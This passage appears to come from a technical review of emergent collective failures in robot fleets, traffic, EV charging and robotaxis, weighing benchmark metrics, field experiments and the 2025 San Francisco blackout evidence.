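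POGEMA's summary scores are less useful for finding emergent failures than their names suggest. "Scalability" measures how computing time grows with the number of robots, not whether the robots still reach their goals. In the lifelong tasks, "Cooperation" is a method's throughput on the puzzle maps divided by the best method's. The League also scores entries against the best one submitted, so if every program jams, the one that jams least still gets the full score.

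"Coordination" is based on the number of attempted collisions, which the simulator blocks:

coordination = 1 − collisions / (robots × steps)

Suppose 64 robots run for 256 steps, and two of them try to enter the same doorway at every step. If each blocked attempt counts as one collision, there are 512 collisions in 16,384 robot-steps, and the score is 0.97. If the two robots wait for each other instead, the score is a perfect 1, even though neither gets through. POGEMA also has an optional setting that lets one of two competing robots move. This would break the tie in Altmann's doorway without changing the robots' policies, so researchers who use POGEMA to study deadlock need to report which setting they chose.

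The warehouses in these benchmarks have no human workers. Jiang and colleagues list other gaps, including uncertain execution, unevenly distributed tasks, and layouts or fleets that change during operation. Skrynnik and colleagues acknowledge that POGEMA doesn't treat communication as a separate part of the environment, which makes it poorly suited to studying radio link failures. They leave teams of robots with different policies, such as a fleet from two manufacturers, to future work.

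### Machines and vehicles that wait in a circle

Congestion slows a system down gradually, whereas a *deadlock* stops some of its parts completely. Imagine a factory cell with two machines, A and B. Some parts need A first and then B, and others need B first and then A. Vehicle 1 carries parts from A to B, and vehicle 2 carries parts from B to A. Each machine and each vehicle can hold one part. The rules are sensible:

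- A machine keeps a processed part until the right vehicle collects it. When it is empty, it takes a part from a waiting vehicle, or a new part from its shelf if no vehicle is waiting.
- A vehicle collects a part as soon as it is ready and unloads only when the next machine is empty.

Now suppose both machines finish at the same moment. Vehicle 1 collects the part from A, and vehicle 2 collects the one from B. While they are on their way, both machines are empty, so each takes a new part from its shelf. The vehicles arrive and wait. When the machines finish again, each needs a vehicle to collect its part, but both vehicles are still loaded. Vehicle 1 is waiting for B, B for vehicle 2, vehicle 2 for A, and A for vehicle 1, so all four stay stuck unless somebody intervenes.

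Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, lists four conditions for a deadlock, which Coffman and colleagues formulated for computers in 1971. The factory cell meets all of them:

1. *Mutual exclusion*: only one part fits in each machine or vehicle.
2. *Hold and wait*: a vehicle keeps its part while it waits for a machine.
3. *No preemption*: nobody takes a part away from its holder by force.
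4. *Circular wait*: each machine or vehicle is waiting for the next one in a closed chain.

Letting a vehicle collect a part only when the next machine is free doesn't prevent the deadlock. If both machines have finished, the part in A can't move until B is empty, and the part in B can't move until A is empty. The vehicles then stand idle instead of loaded, and the circle has two members instead of four. Limiting the cell to three parts at a time does work, because the two machines and two vehicles have four places between them and one is always free. But somebody then has to count the parts in the whole cell, which neither machine can do alone. If A and B come from different makers, their owners have to agree on who keeps the count.

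For this cell, F\* might require every part to leave within two hours without any vehicle hitting a person or a machine. The local specifications are the two rules above. The deadlock causes parts to miss the deadline, although no vehicle hits anything.

### What factory simulations test

Müller concluded from a literature review that researchers lacked standard test cases for deadlocks in path finding, and so designed a set of *reference models*. They range from a single narrow passage to warehouses and a production site. On the production site, Müller compared two kinds of method using four vehicles. *Conflict-based search* (CBS) plans collision-free paths for all vehicles before any of them moves. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, trained vehicles to choose their own moves during operation. CBS solved 77% of the tasks and PPO solved 97%, although CBS usually needed fewer steps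 when it succeeded (a median of 38, compared with 44).

Many of CBS's failures were probably timeouts, so the difference doesn't show that CBS caused more deadlocks. Müller counted a task as solved only if the program found paths within a minute, and CBS doesn't plan paths that block each other. A success rate that counts both timeouts and blocked vehicles as failures is hard to use as evidence about emergence.

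Müller then added vehicles to the same site. PPO, which had been trained with four, still had a high success rate with eight. The rate dropped steeply beyond ten, and PPO failed completely with eighteen vehicles, compared with thirteen for CBS.

These tests measure whether the vehicles arrive, how many steps they need and how long the program takes. Collisions are part of the training signal, but the comparison doesn't report them, so it doesn't test safety. Müller also built a more detailed model in continuous space, with two stations that have part buffers, which is closer to the factory cell above. In that model, the vehicles earn reward for deliveries and for keeping the stations busy, and lose reward for collisions.

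Preventing deadlock can reduce throughput. In earlier warehouse simulations that Müller reports, one layout allowed only a single vehicle into a storage aisle at a time. This prevented deadlocks in the aisle, but throughput fell once there were more than about five to seven vehicles, because they spent more time queueing. No strategy was best in every layout, and in some it was better to let deadlocks happen and then reroute one of the vehicles.

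A benchmark also has to detect a *livelock*, in which agents keep moving without making progress. In Müller's example, two storage machines need the same shelf. Each backs away to let the other in, then both return and back away again. A benchmark can detect this by setting a deadline for each part, but not by checking for stationary machines.

The grid tests use only one kind of vehicle, and no people cross the vehicles' paths. One of Müller's earlier studies included disruptions that reduced the number of available vehicles, but the comparison between CBS and PPO has no breakdowns. This is a serious omission for a benchmark about deadlock, because a broken vehicle in a narrow passage can start a circular wait among vehicles that would otherwise have passed each other.

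### Cheap electricity and a new peak

Car chargers can fail collectively without interacting directly. Suppose a town has 500 home chargers of 7 kW each, and electricity becomes cheap at 10 p.m. Each car needs 14 kWh, or two hours of charging, by 6 a.m. If every charger starts at 10 p.m., together they draw 500 × 7 kW = 3.5 MW. Spreading the same energy evenly over the eight cheap hours would reduce the draw to 0.875 MW.

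Say the rest of the town uses 1.5 MW at ten in the evening, and the old peak was 3 MW at dinner time. With all the chargers running, demand reaches 5 MW, so a price designed to move consumption away from the peak has created a higher one. The specifications might be:

- **F\*:** the town never draws more than 4 MW, and every car has the charge it needs by 6 a.m.
- **F̂ᵢ:** charger i fills its car by 6 a.m. at the lowest price and never draws more than 7 kW.

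Every charger satisfies F̂ᵢ, but the town violates F\*. As in the tie at Altmann's door, identical agents respond to the same information in the same way. Here a little randomness is enough to fix the problem, and no charger needs information about the others. If each charger starts at a random time between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., about a third of them run at the busiest times, drawing roughly 1.2 MW. A price that rises with demand might not work as well, because the chargers could all move to eleven o'clock and create the same peak an hour later.

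### CityLearn

CityLearn comes closest to measuring this of the available benchmarks. It is a simulator in which researchers test controllers for batteries, chargers and other equipment in a group of buildings. *CityLearn v2* (2024) already included power cuts and a standard set of measures. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) adds members who join or leave, deadlines for household appliances, and limits on how much power each building can draw.

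CityLearn reports separate results for the district and for its members. District measures include the energy imported from the grid, the highest peak, emissions and how abruptly demand changes. Member measures cover costs, breaches of a building's power limit, appliance cycles that missed their deadline and cars that left without enough charge. This split matches the difference between F\* and F̂ᵢ well; for example, a building can stay within its own limit all year while the district's peak rises.

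Fonseca and colleagues simulated one year in a community with shared solar power and electric cars. All the controllers below faced the same 2,757 car departures:

| Controller | Cost (thousand euros) | Grid import (MWh) | Peak (kW) | Cars with minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 28.7 | 166.8 | 104.7 | 100% |
| Simple price response | 24.4 | 145.4 | 121.4 | 100% |
| Response to price, sun and peaks | 22.3 | 135.2 | about 105 | 93.8% |
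| Response to the whole community's surplus | 22.0 | 133.3 | 104.6 | 93.8% |

The simple price response cut costs by 15% but raised the peak by 16%. Synchronised charging would produce this result, but Fonseca and colleagues don't say what caused the higher peak, and the controllers may also have used the batteries differently. Rerunning the same controller with random start times would show how much of the peak comes from synchronisation.

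The two more advanced controllers avoided the higher peak at even lower cost, but about 170 cars left with less than their minimum charge. An engineer who looked only at the district's figures would choose one of these two without noticing the undercharged cars.

The yearly comparison uses hourly averages, which can hide short peaks. In a separate test, Fonseca and colleagues compared one artificial year of electricity use at three time resolutions. The highest peak was 96.8 kW in hourly data, 188.2 kW in 15-minute data and 281.5 kW in 15-second data, although the total energy was the same. If the town's 500 chargers all ran together for six minutes, an hourly average would show 350 kW instead of 3.5 MW.

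CityLearn v3 covers breakdowns and communication loss better than the warehouse benchmarks do. Researchers can make a meter stop reporting, bias a price forecast, drop a command on its way to a battery or take equipment out of service. The simulator records both what the controller requested and what the equipment did, so researchers can tell a lost command from a bad decision. In a one-week test, losing the battery commands for four hours raised net consumption by about 25 kWh per hour in those hours and left the week's peak unchanged.

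The published comparison runs one type of controller at a time, so it can't show what happens when chargers from several makers respond to the same price with different software. The simulated residents are also simpler than real ones. The scenario sets their departures and appliance deadlines, and no resident in the yearly comparison switches permanently to immediate charging out of frustration with an empty battery.

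### Benchmarks for a whole city

Smart city research often deals with one service at a time. The survey *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (2026) describes TrafficClaw, which combines traffic signals, motorways, public transport and taxis in one simulated environment. This is broad for a traffic model but covers only transport. The survey's electricity example, Grid-Agent, is a separate system that plans actions for a power grid and checks them in a simulation before use.

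Some failures spread from one service to another. A power cut can switch off traffic lights and mobile-phone masts at once. Chargers that lose their connection might fall back on a default setting and start as soon as the electricity returns, which would bring back the 3.5 MW peak while the grid is weak. CityLearn can simulate the chargers, and SUMO can simulate the cars at a junction where the lights are out, but neither shows how one problem leads to the other.

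*A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy* (2026) links three existing models of Chicago. Where people travel determines which buildings are occupied and how much energy those buildings use, so a traffic jam can change a building's consumption. The platform produces forecasts up to 2045 for city planners. It isn't a test for autonomous agents, and its models don't include the power grid or a communications network.

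There seems to be no established benchmark that joins traffic, power and communications. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) proposes something closer to this, a virtual city with floods and power cuts where agents have to reconcile conflicting goals such as fast delivery and pedestrian safety, but there are no results yet.

Fonseca and colleagues point to two existing tools for connecting separate simulators, HELICS and mosaik, which synchronise models from different fields and pass data between them. Users of both tools must supply the models and decide how to evaluate the result, so somebody would still have to write F\* for the city.

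## Experiments with real robots and real vehicles

Experiments with real drivers can reveal collective behaviour that nobody programmed, because researchers don't have to specify how the drivers behave, as they do in a traffic simulation. The best-known example used only a circular track and about 20 cars.

### A traffic jam without a bottleneck

In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008), Sugiyama and colleagues had about 20 cars drive round a single-lane ring. The ring had no junctions or narrow stretches, but a stop-and-go wave formed. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) credits Sugiyama's team with the first experiments to show that waves can arise in this way. Such waves start when one driver brakes slightly and the next brakes a little harder to be safe. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join at the back,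 so the jam travels backwards.

If F\* requires steady traffic, the wave is an emergent failure. Every driver follows the car ahead without hitting it. The failure also meets the stricter test that combines Altmann's two definitions, because a car alone on the ring could hold a constant speed and so satisfy F\*.

Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment in Arizona on a slightly larger ring, 260 metres in circumference, with 21 or 22 cars. A computer could take over speed control of one car while a person steered it. A camera at the centre tracked all the cars, and a device in each one logged its fuel use. Each run lasted seven to ten minutes.

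The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" if a gap opened. These instructions kept the drivers from smoothing the wave themselves, so any improvement had to come from the controlled car. They may also have made the waves stronger than they would be with more relaxed drivers.

The controlled car damped the wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic. When the car in front sped up, a gap opened, and the gap closed again when that car braked. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

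- **Experiment A** used a program called FollowerStopper. An observer chose a target speed, and the car held it unless the gap in front became too short. If the car was closing in at 3 metres per second, for example, it began to slow down at a gap of 15 metres and aimed for a full stop at 7.5 metres.
- **Experiment B** used no automation. A trained driver tried to hold a speed that an observer gave him.
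- **Experiment C** used a program that calculated its target from the car's own average speed over the last 38 seconds, which is about one lap.

The table compares the traffic during the first wave with the best period under control.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
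| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The evidence that one car can damp the wave is strong, because each run contains something close to a matched baseline. In experiments A and B, the wave came back after the controlled car returned to ordinary driving, with the same drivers on the same track. It also came back in experiment A when the observer set the target speed to 8 metres per second, which was faster than the rest of the traffic could go.

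The evidence for higher throughput is weaker. In experiment A, throughput was highest (2,133 cars per hour) after the controller was turned off, and in experiment C it fell slightly while the controller was on. Choosing the best controlled period also makes the results look better. When the observer in experiment A returned to the most successful target speed later in the run, the standard deviation was 1.14 metres per second, compared with 0.64 the first time.

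### String stability

These waves tend to form when a line of vehicles is not *string stable*. A line is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. Suppose each car enlarges a dip in speed by 10%. A dip of 1 km/h at the front becomes 1.1 km/h at the second car, 1.21 km/h at the third, and 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 km/h twenty cars behind the front. If each car instead reduced the dip by 10%, only about 0.12 km/h would remain at that point.

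Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which keeps a chosen distance from the car ahead, could make traffic better or worse in this respect. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from 2018. Since the manufacturers' software is secret, they described each car's behaviour with an equation:

acceleration = k₁(s − η − T·v) + k₂(u − v)

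Here s is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the car ahead. T is the time gap the system tries to keep, and η is the distance it would leave at a standstill. The number k₁ measures how strongly the car reacts to a wrong gap, and k₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed.

To test for string stability, imagine that the speed of the car ahead swings gently up and down with frequency ω. Without any sensor delay, the follower's swing divided by the leader's is R, where

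R² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / [(k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁T)²ω²]

The line is string stable if R never exceeds 1, and some algebra reduces this to

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

For one of the cars at its shortest following distance, Gunter and colleagues found k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and T = 0.82 seconds. The left-hand side is then about 0.59, far below 2. It ranges from about 0.3 to 0.9 across the published values for all seven cars at their shortest and longest settings. Gunter and colleagues, who included a sensor delay and therefore needed a numerical method, also found all seven cars string unstable at both settings.

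A further test compared one model with a real line of cars. A lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed using adaptive cruise control (ACC) at its shortest following setting. Each braked harder than the one before it. By the last car, the 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an increase of about 23% per car. That car fell below the minimum speed for its ACC, which handed control back to the driver. In a simulation with the fitted equation, the last car stayed above this minimum, so the model had underestimated how much the slowdown would grow.

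Each of these cars follows at roughly the chosen distance without hitting the car ahead, so a test of one car behind another could count as a success. The same two-car test can also measure whether the follower enlarges a dip. If the local specification forbids this for every kind of dip, each car's R is at most 1. Because the ratios multiply, a line of such cars then can't amplify a disturbance, however long the line is. String stability is therefore a rare case in which engineers can prevent a collective failure by testing one car at a time.

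With the values of k₁ and k₂ above, the fix would require a time gap of about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.8. At 50 mph, that adds roughly 37 metres between cars, so fewer cars fit on the road. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which cars that exchanged data achieved string stability, but commercial cars didn't offer that kind of connection at the time.

String instability also doesn't mean that every disturbance grows. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, although simulated lines of moderate length could damp some disturbances. The tests also don't show that ACC is worse than human driving. The 2019 platoon study left that comparison to future work. Manufacturers may have changed their software since 2018, so a benchmark would have to repeat the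 tests on current cars.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

On a real motorway, drivers can change lanes, and a large gap in front of a cautious car encourages them to do so. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities, tested wave damping under these conditions on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* dates the test to 14–18 November 2022 and describes the fleet as 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues. The research papers describe a more mixed fleet, and at least one Toyota took part.

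*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, the project's overview paper, describes a control system with two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, calculated target speeds from outside traffic feeds and data sent back by the controlled cars, then sent these speeds to the cars over the mobile-phone network. A second program in each car adjusted the car's speed in place of the standard adaptive cruise control (ACC). The team tried several kinds of program for this second layer, including some trained by reinforcement learning.

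*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) says that these programs controlled only speed, not steering, and that the cars did not communicate with one another. It also says that the outside traffic feed gave the Speed Planner only average speeds over stretches of 500 to 800 metres, with all lanes combined, and arrived about three minutes late. Where no controlled car was near a wave, the planner therefore had only coarse and outdated information about it.

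The learning programs trained in a single-lane simulation. A lead car repeated speeds recorded on Interstate 24, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. No car could cut in, although cars often do on a four-lane motorway. Simulated cars may also be physically unrealistic. Members of the team note that a simulated car can jump from 0 to 60 mph in an instant (INFORMS, 2023).

The team measured the traffic with I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 video cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the road. Software tracks each vehicle from camera to camera and reconstructs its path. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* reports a test stretch of 14.5 km, so the cameras covered less than half of it.

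### What one of the cars did

The most detailed result concerns one Toyota RAV4 on the morning of 16 November. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, gave it a program that calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. The first ensures the car can stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The second brings it towards the target speed, and the third responds to the car ahead as gently as safety allows.

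Hayat and colleagues followed the traffic in the RAV4's lane through one wave. They compared the variance of speed (the square of the standard deviation) for cars behind the RAV4 with that for cars up to 1,400 metres in front of it:

| Cars behind the RAV4, up to | Variance compared with cars in front |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
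| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The smoothing is large close to the car and disappears with distance. The paper's introduction reports a 50% reduction over 1.4 km, which contradicts the paper's own table above. The effect still extends about twice the length of the Arizona ring.

This is much weaker evidence than the ring experiment. It covers one car and one wave, and the cars in front are not a matched baseline, because a wave can grow or fade by itself as it moves along a road. Hayat and colleagues also looked at a lane without a controlled car, where the wave passed through the whole region. That makes it less likely that the wave in the controlled car's lane faded by itself, but traffic differs between lanes. Switching the controller on and off over many waves, as Stern and colleagues did on the ring, would show how much of the difference the controller caused.

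The road tests also had problems that had not occurred on the ring. The RAV4's sensor stopped detecting the car ahead several times. If the program then assumed that car was still moving slowly, the RAV4 could fall so far behind that its radar would never detect the car again. Hayat and colleagues prevented this by having the program gradually increase its estimate of the gap. The controller could also switch off when another car cut in closely, and it couldn't start below 20 mph. In slow traffic, the driver sometimes had to carry out the program's commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the computer.

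### How certain is the effect of the whole fleet?

*Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) describes the test as probably the largest of its kind and says the team reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers, but it gives no figures. The abstracts of the overview paper and of *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* don't state the size of the effect either. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that a program developed for this road yields notable fuel savings with only a small share of controlled cars, but those savings were not measured on the 100-car fleet.

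A fleet-wide effect would be hard to measure even if it were large. The team expected the controlled cars to make up only 1% to 3% of traffic, and demand, weather and accidents change from day to day. Fuel use is especially hard to measure because it depends on small changes in speed. *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) reports that the cameras capture the overall pattern of waves very well, but gaps and errors in the paths of individual vehicles hinder energy estimates.

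The Interstate 24 test therefore shows that a fleet of this size can operate in rush-hour traffic, and that one of its cars probably smoothed the traffic for several hundred metres behind it. The benefit of all 100 cars together remains uncertain.

### One robot swarm at four levels

Unlike these road experiments, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts from a written global specification. The researchers, working at the University of Bristol, studied a swarm that could run a public cloakroom by fetching and storing people's coats. They used a formal model, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots.

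The test arena measured 3.7 by 3.7 metres and contained five round robots, each 25 cm across. A robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers (small platforms for transporting coats), drove underneath, lifted it and wandered on until it reached the delivery area. Two of the safety rules, which come from an earlier assurance process called AERoS, were:

- **Fire exit:** no robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may enter the amber zone around it.
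- **Density:** fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area.

The formal model describes the swarm as a whole rather than following individual robots. It gives the probability that robots are searching, picking up a carrier, dropping one off or avoiding a collision at each moment. Abeywickrama and colleagues filled in the model with data from the two simulations and used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to test it against about 55 statements in temporal logic.

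| Level | Runs of 200 seconds | Fire-exit rule | Density rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | None of its own | Violated | Violated |
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | Violated | Violated |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | Violated | Not checked |
| Real robots | 5 | Violated | Not checked |

The robots blocked the fire exit at all four levels, and they blocked it for longer in the more realistic tests. In the detailed simulation, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds per run, compared with 73 seconds in the real arena. Two or more robots were in the amber zone for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 seconds in the arena. In the formal model, a robot was in the red zone at 14 of 200 time steps using data from the simple simulation, and at 46 of 200 using data from the detailed one.

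The real robots ran the same code as the detailed simulation, so the difference between 46 and 73 seconds can't be due to the code. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute it to the robots' random movement and to small inaccuracies that build up during a run. Five runs are too few to separate these causes. The tracking cameras also sometimes lost a robot, for instance when it was underneath a carrier, and one gap lasted 22.8 seconds. Because the researchers used the nearest available measurement for each second, a missing robot could be counted as in the red zone after it had left, or as outside after it had entered.

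The designers added a separate state for dropping off a carrier to the simple simulation after feedback from the engineers who were verifying the system, not because a disagreement between the two levels had exposed the mistake. The formal analysis revealed another possible problem. In the data from the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding collisions than doing their work, which could lead to a livelock. The designers plan to add random timeouts, much like the random start times that would spread out the car chargers.

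### How close this comes to a benchmark

The study by Abeywickrama and colleagues is the nearest precedent for connecting a formal model to a physical system. The swarm proofs described earlier apply only to a model, and the ring-road experiments have no formal specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote down what the whole swarm must do, expressed it in logic, and tested the same fire-exit rule in simulation and on robots in a matching arena. They would therefore have noticed if the model had satisfied the rule but the real robots had broken it.

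However, the formal model summarises simulated runs, so it is not independent evidence. It inherits any mistake in the simulations and can be expected to agree with them. A stronger test would be to derive the model from the robots' program and use it to predict how often they will block the exit, before running them in the arena.

The fire-exit violation may also not be an emergent failure in the strict sense. The red zone covers about 11% of the arena, and a robot wandering at random would eventually enter it even with no other robots present. Running one robot by itself would settle this. The limit on the amber zone is a better test because it takes two robots to break it, although two robots could also be there at the same time by chance, without influencing each other.

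With five robots, a single stationary robot breaks the density rule, because 10% of five is half a robot. The rule makes more sense for a swarm of 100, so a benchmark that tests several swarm sizes would need to check that each rule keeps its meaning at every size.

### What physical experiments can't provide

The fire-exit problem was easy to find because it happened all the time. If it had occurred in only one run out of 1,000, five physical runs would have had a 0.5% chance of showing it, while 1,000 simulated runs would have had a 63% chance. Five runs without a failure would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Abeywickrama and colleagues say cost kept them from running more physical trials.

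The problem is far greater on roads. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate that it would take billions of kilometres of road tests to show with enough confidence that an automated driving system is safe. It adds that results from tests with a handful of cars may not hold for traffic as a whole.

Researchers also have to keep physical experiments safe, which excludes many of the conditions that matter most. On the Arizona ring, drivers had instructions to steer out of the circle in an emergency, and the controlled car drove slightly further out than the others so that the car behind could pass it. In the ACC test, an extra car followed the line at a greater distance to watch for danger. Researchers could not ethically remove these precautions to study how a stop-and-go wave causes a pile-up.

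One compromise is the *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, in which a real car drives on a closed track while its computer simulates the surrounding traffic. A collision with a simulated car does no damage, and researchers can repeat the same traffic for each controller, which gives them a matched baseline. For *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022), the researchers drove each test once in each direction because the track's slope and the weather changed fuel economy by 2% to 3%. In a similar experiment, *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) found that automated cars smoothed the movement of the 11 vehicles behind them.

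Those 11 vehicles were simulated. The method represents one car's engine, brakes and sensors realistically, but the collective effect depends on how a programmer expects other drivers to react.

Small robots or model cars would make every participant real and collisions cheap. But shrinking a car changes how it moves relative to its size. A full-sized car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. A 1:10 model should stop in 4 metres, so with the same braking it has to drive at 6.3 metres per second, not the 2 metres per second you get by dividing the speed by ten. Everything on the model road then happens about three times as fast, so the cars' sensors and computers must also react three times as fast. If they don't, a line of model cars could be string unstable even though the full-sized cars are not.

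Scale matters less for slow indoor robots such as those in Bristol, where five robots and three carriers served as a small version of a cloakroom for events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The arena contained no guests, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when people crowd towards the fire exit while the robots are still retrieving coats.

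## What deployed fleets have shown

The road experiments described so far involved at most 100 controlled cars, and the researchers tried to keep emergencies out of them. Robotaxi companies run larger fleets every day, on streets they share with ambulances and crowds. A jam in such a fleet involves real vehicles and people, but nobody has set up the conditions to isolate its cause.

### The San Francisco blackout

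On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Smart Cities Dive, the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. If a car's software is uncertain, the car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go, and waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* explains that the assistant advises the car on the safest action but doesn't take control of it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

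Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline:

- **From noon**, the cars met some dark signals but had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- **At about 3 p.m.**, the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
- **At about 5 p.m.**, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Replies slowed down, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited.
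- **At about 5:55 p.m.**, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after over 96% of these the car drove off by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, which averaged just under two per car.

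*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of them, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its way.

The surge in requests cannot have caused all of this. At 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge, firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo that was in the way. The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., so slow replies may have contributed to its delay. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspension prevented new trips, but cars still out had to get off the same dark streets.

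### How a backlog forms

At first, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo says that requests arrived faster than its assistants could answer them. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Suppose 40 assistants each clear two requests a minute, or 80 in total, and a fleet of 800 cars makes 400 dark-signal crossings a minute. If the cars ask for confirmation at 10% of crossings, they send 40 requests a minute, which the assistants handle easily. Above 20%, requests arrive faster than the assistants can clear them. At 25%, the cars send 100 requests a minute, and the queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute.

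The request rate could rise without any change in the cars' rule, because the junctions may have become harder to judge. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car kept going in a quieter area, even with people crossing the street, but then stopped at a busy junction where the lights were out and many people were crossing.

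A larger fleet has the same effect. With a request rate of 10%, 1,600 of the invented cars would use up all 80 replies a minute, and any more would create a queue. This fits Waymo's account that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, found that they worked in smaller outages, and is now adapting them to its current scale.

The queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car crosses no junctions and so sends no new requests. With a request rate of 25%, each moving car sends one request every eight minutes on average. Once 160 cars are waiting, the other 640 send only 80 requests a minute, and the queue stops growing.

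But the waiting cars have started to block the road. Suppose the traffic around them becomes so disordered that an assistant needs a minute for each reply instead of 30 seconds. The team can then clear only 40 requests a minute, and the queue grows until 480 cars are waiting.

| Crossings that need a reply | Time per reply | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 seconds | about 20 | 30 seconds |
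| 25% | 30 seconds | 160 | 2 minutes |
| 25% | 1 minute | 480 | 12 minutes |

Doubling the time per reply makes the wait six times as long. The example ignores random variation and the cars stuck behind a waiting one. Those cars would reach fewer junctions and send fewer requests, but they would still be part of the jam.

Waymo's main repair reduces the number of requests by letting the company mark a region as blacked out and tell the whole fleet. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director who says that cars at dark lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the example, this would bring the request rate back below 20%, but no person would check the crossings where a car has misjudged the situation. Like the repairs to Altmann's gridworlds, this one gives the agents information they lacked.

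### Robotaxis that block robotaxis

Images from the blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first, which may be difficult if both the driving software and the remote assistance treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Smith calls his explanations speculation, and he wrote most of them before Waymo published its own.

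For example, suppose car 1 stops at a dark junction and asks for help at 5:10 p.m. Car 2 stops at the next junction and asks at 5:12, and the traffic behind it fills the road that car 1 needs to enter. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival helps car 1 first, but car 1 can't move until car 2 has gone. By then conditions at car 1's junction may have changed, and car 1 may have to ask again. If the assistant helped car 2 first, both cars could get moving.

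Smith also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since started to triage operational problems. This fits Smith's suspicion, but it doesn't show that assistants answered requests in a bad order that night.

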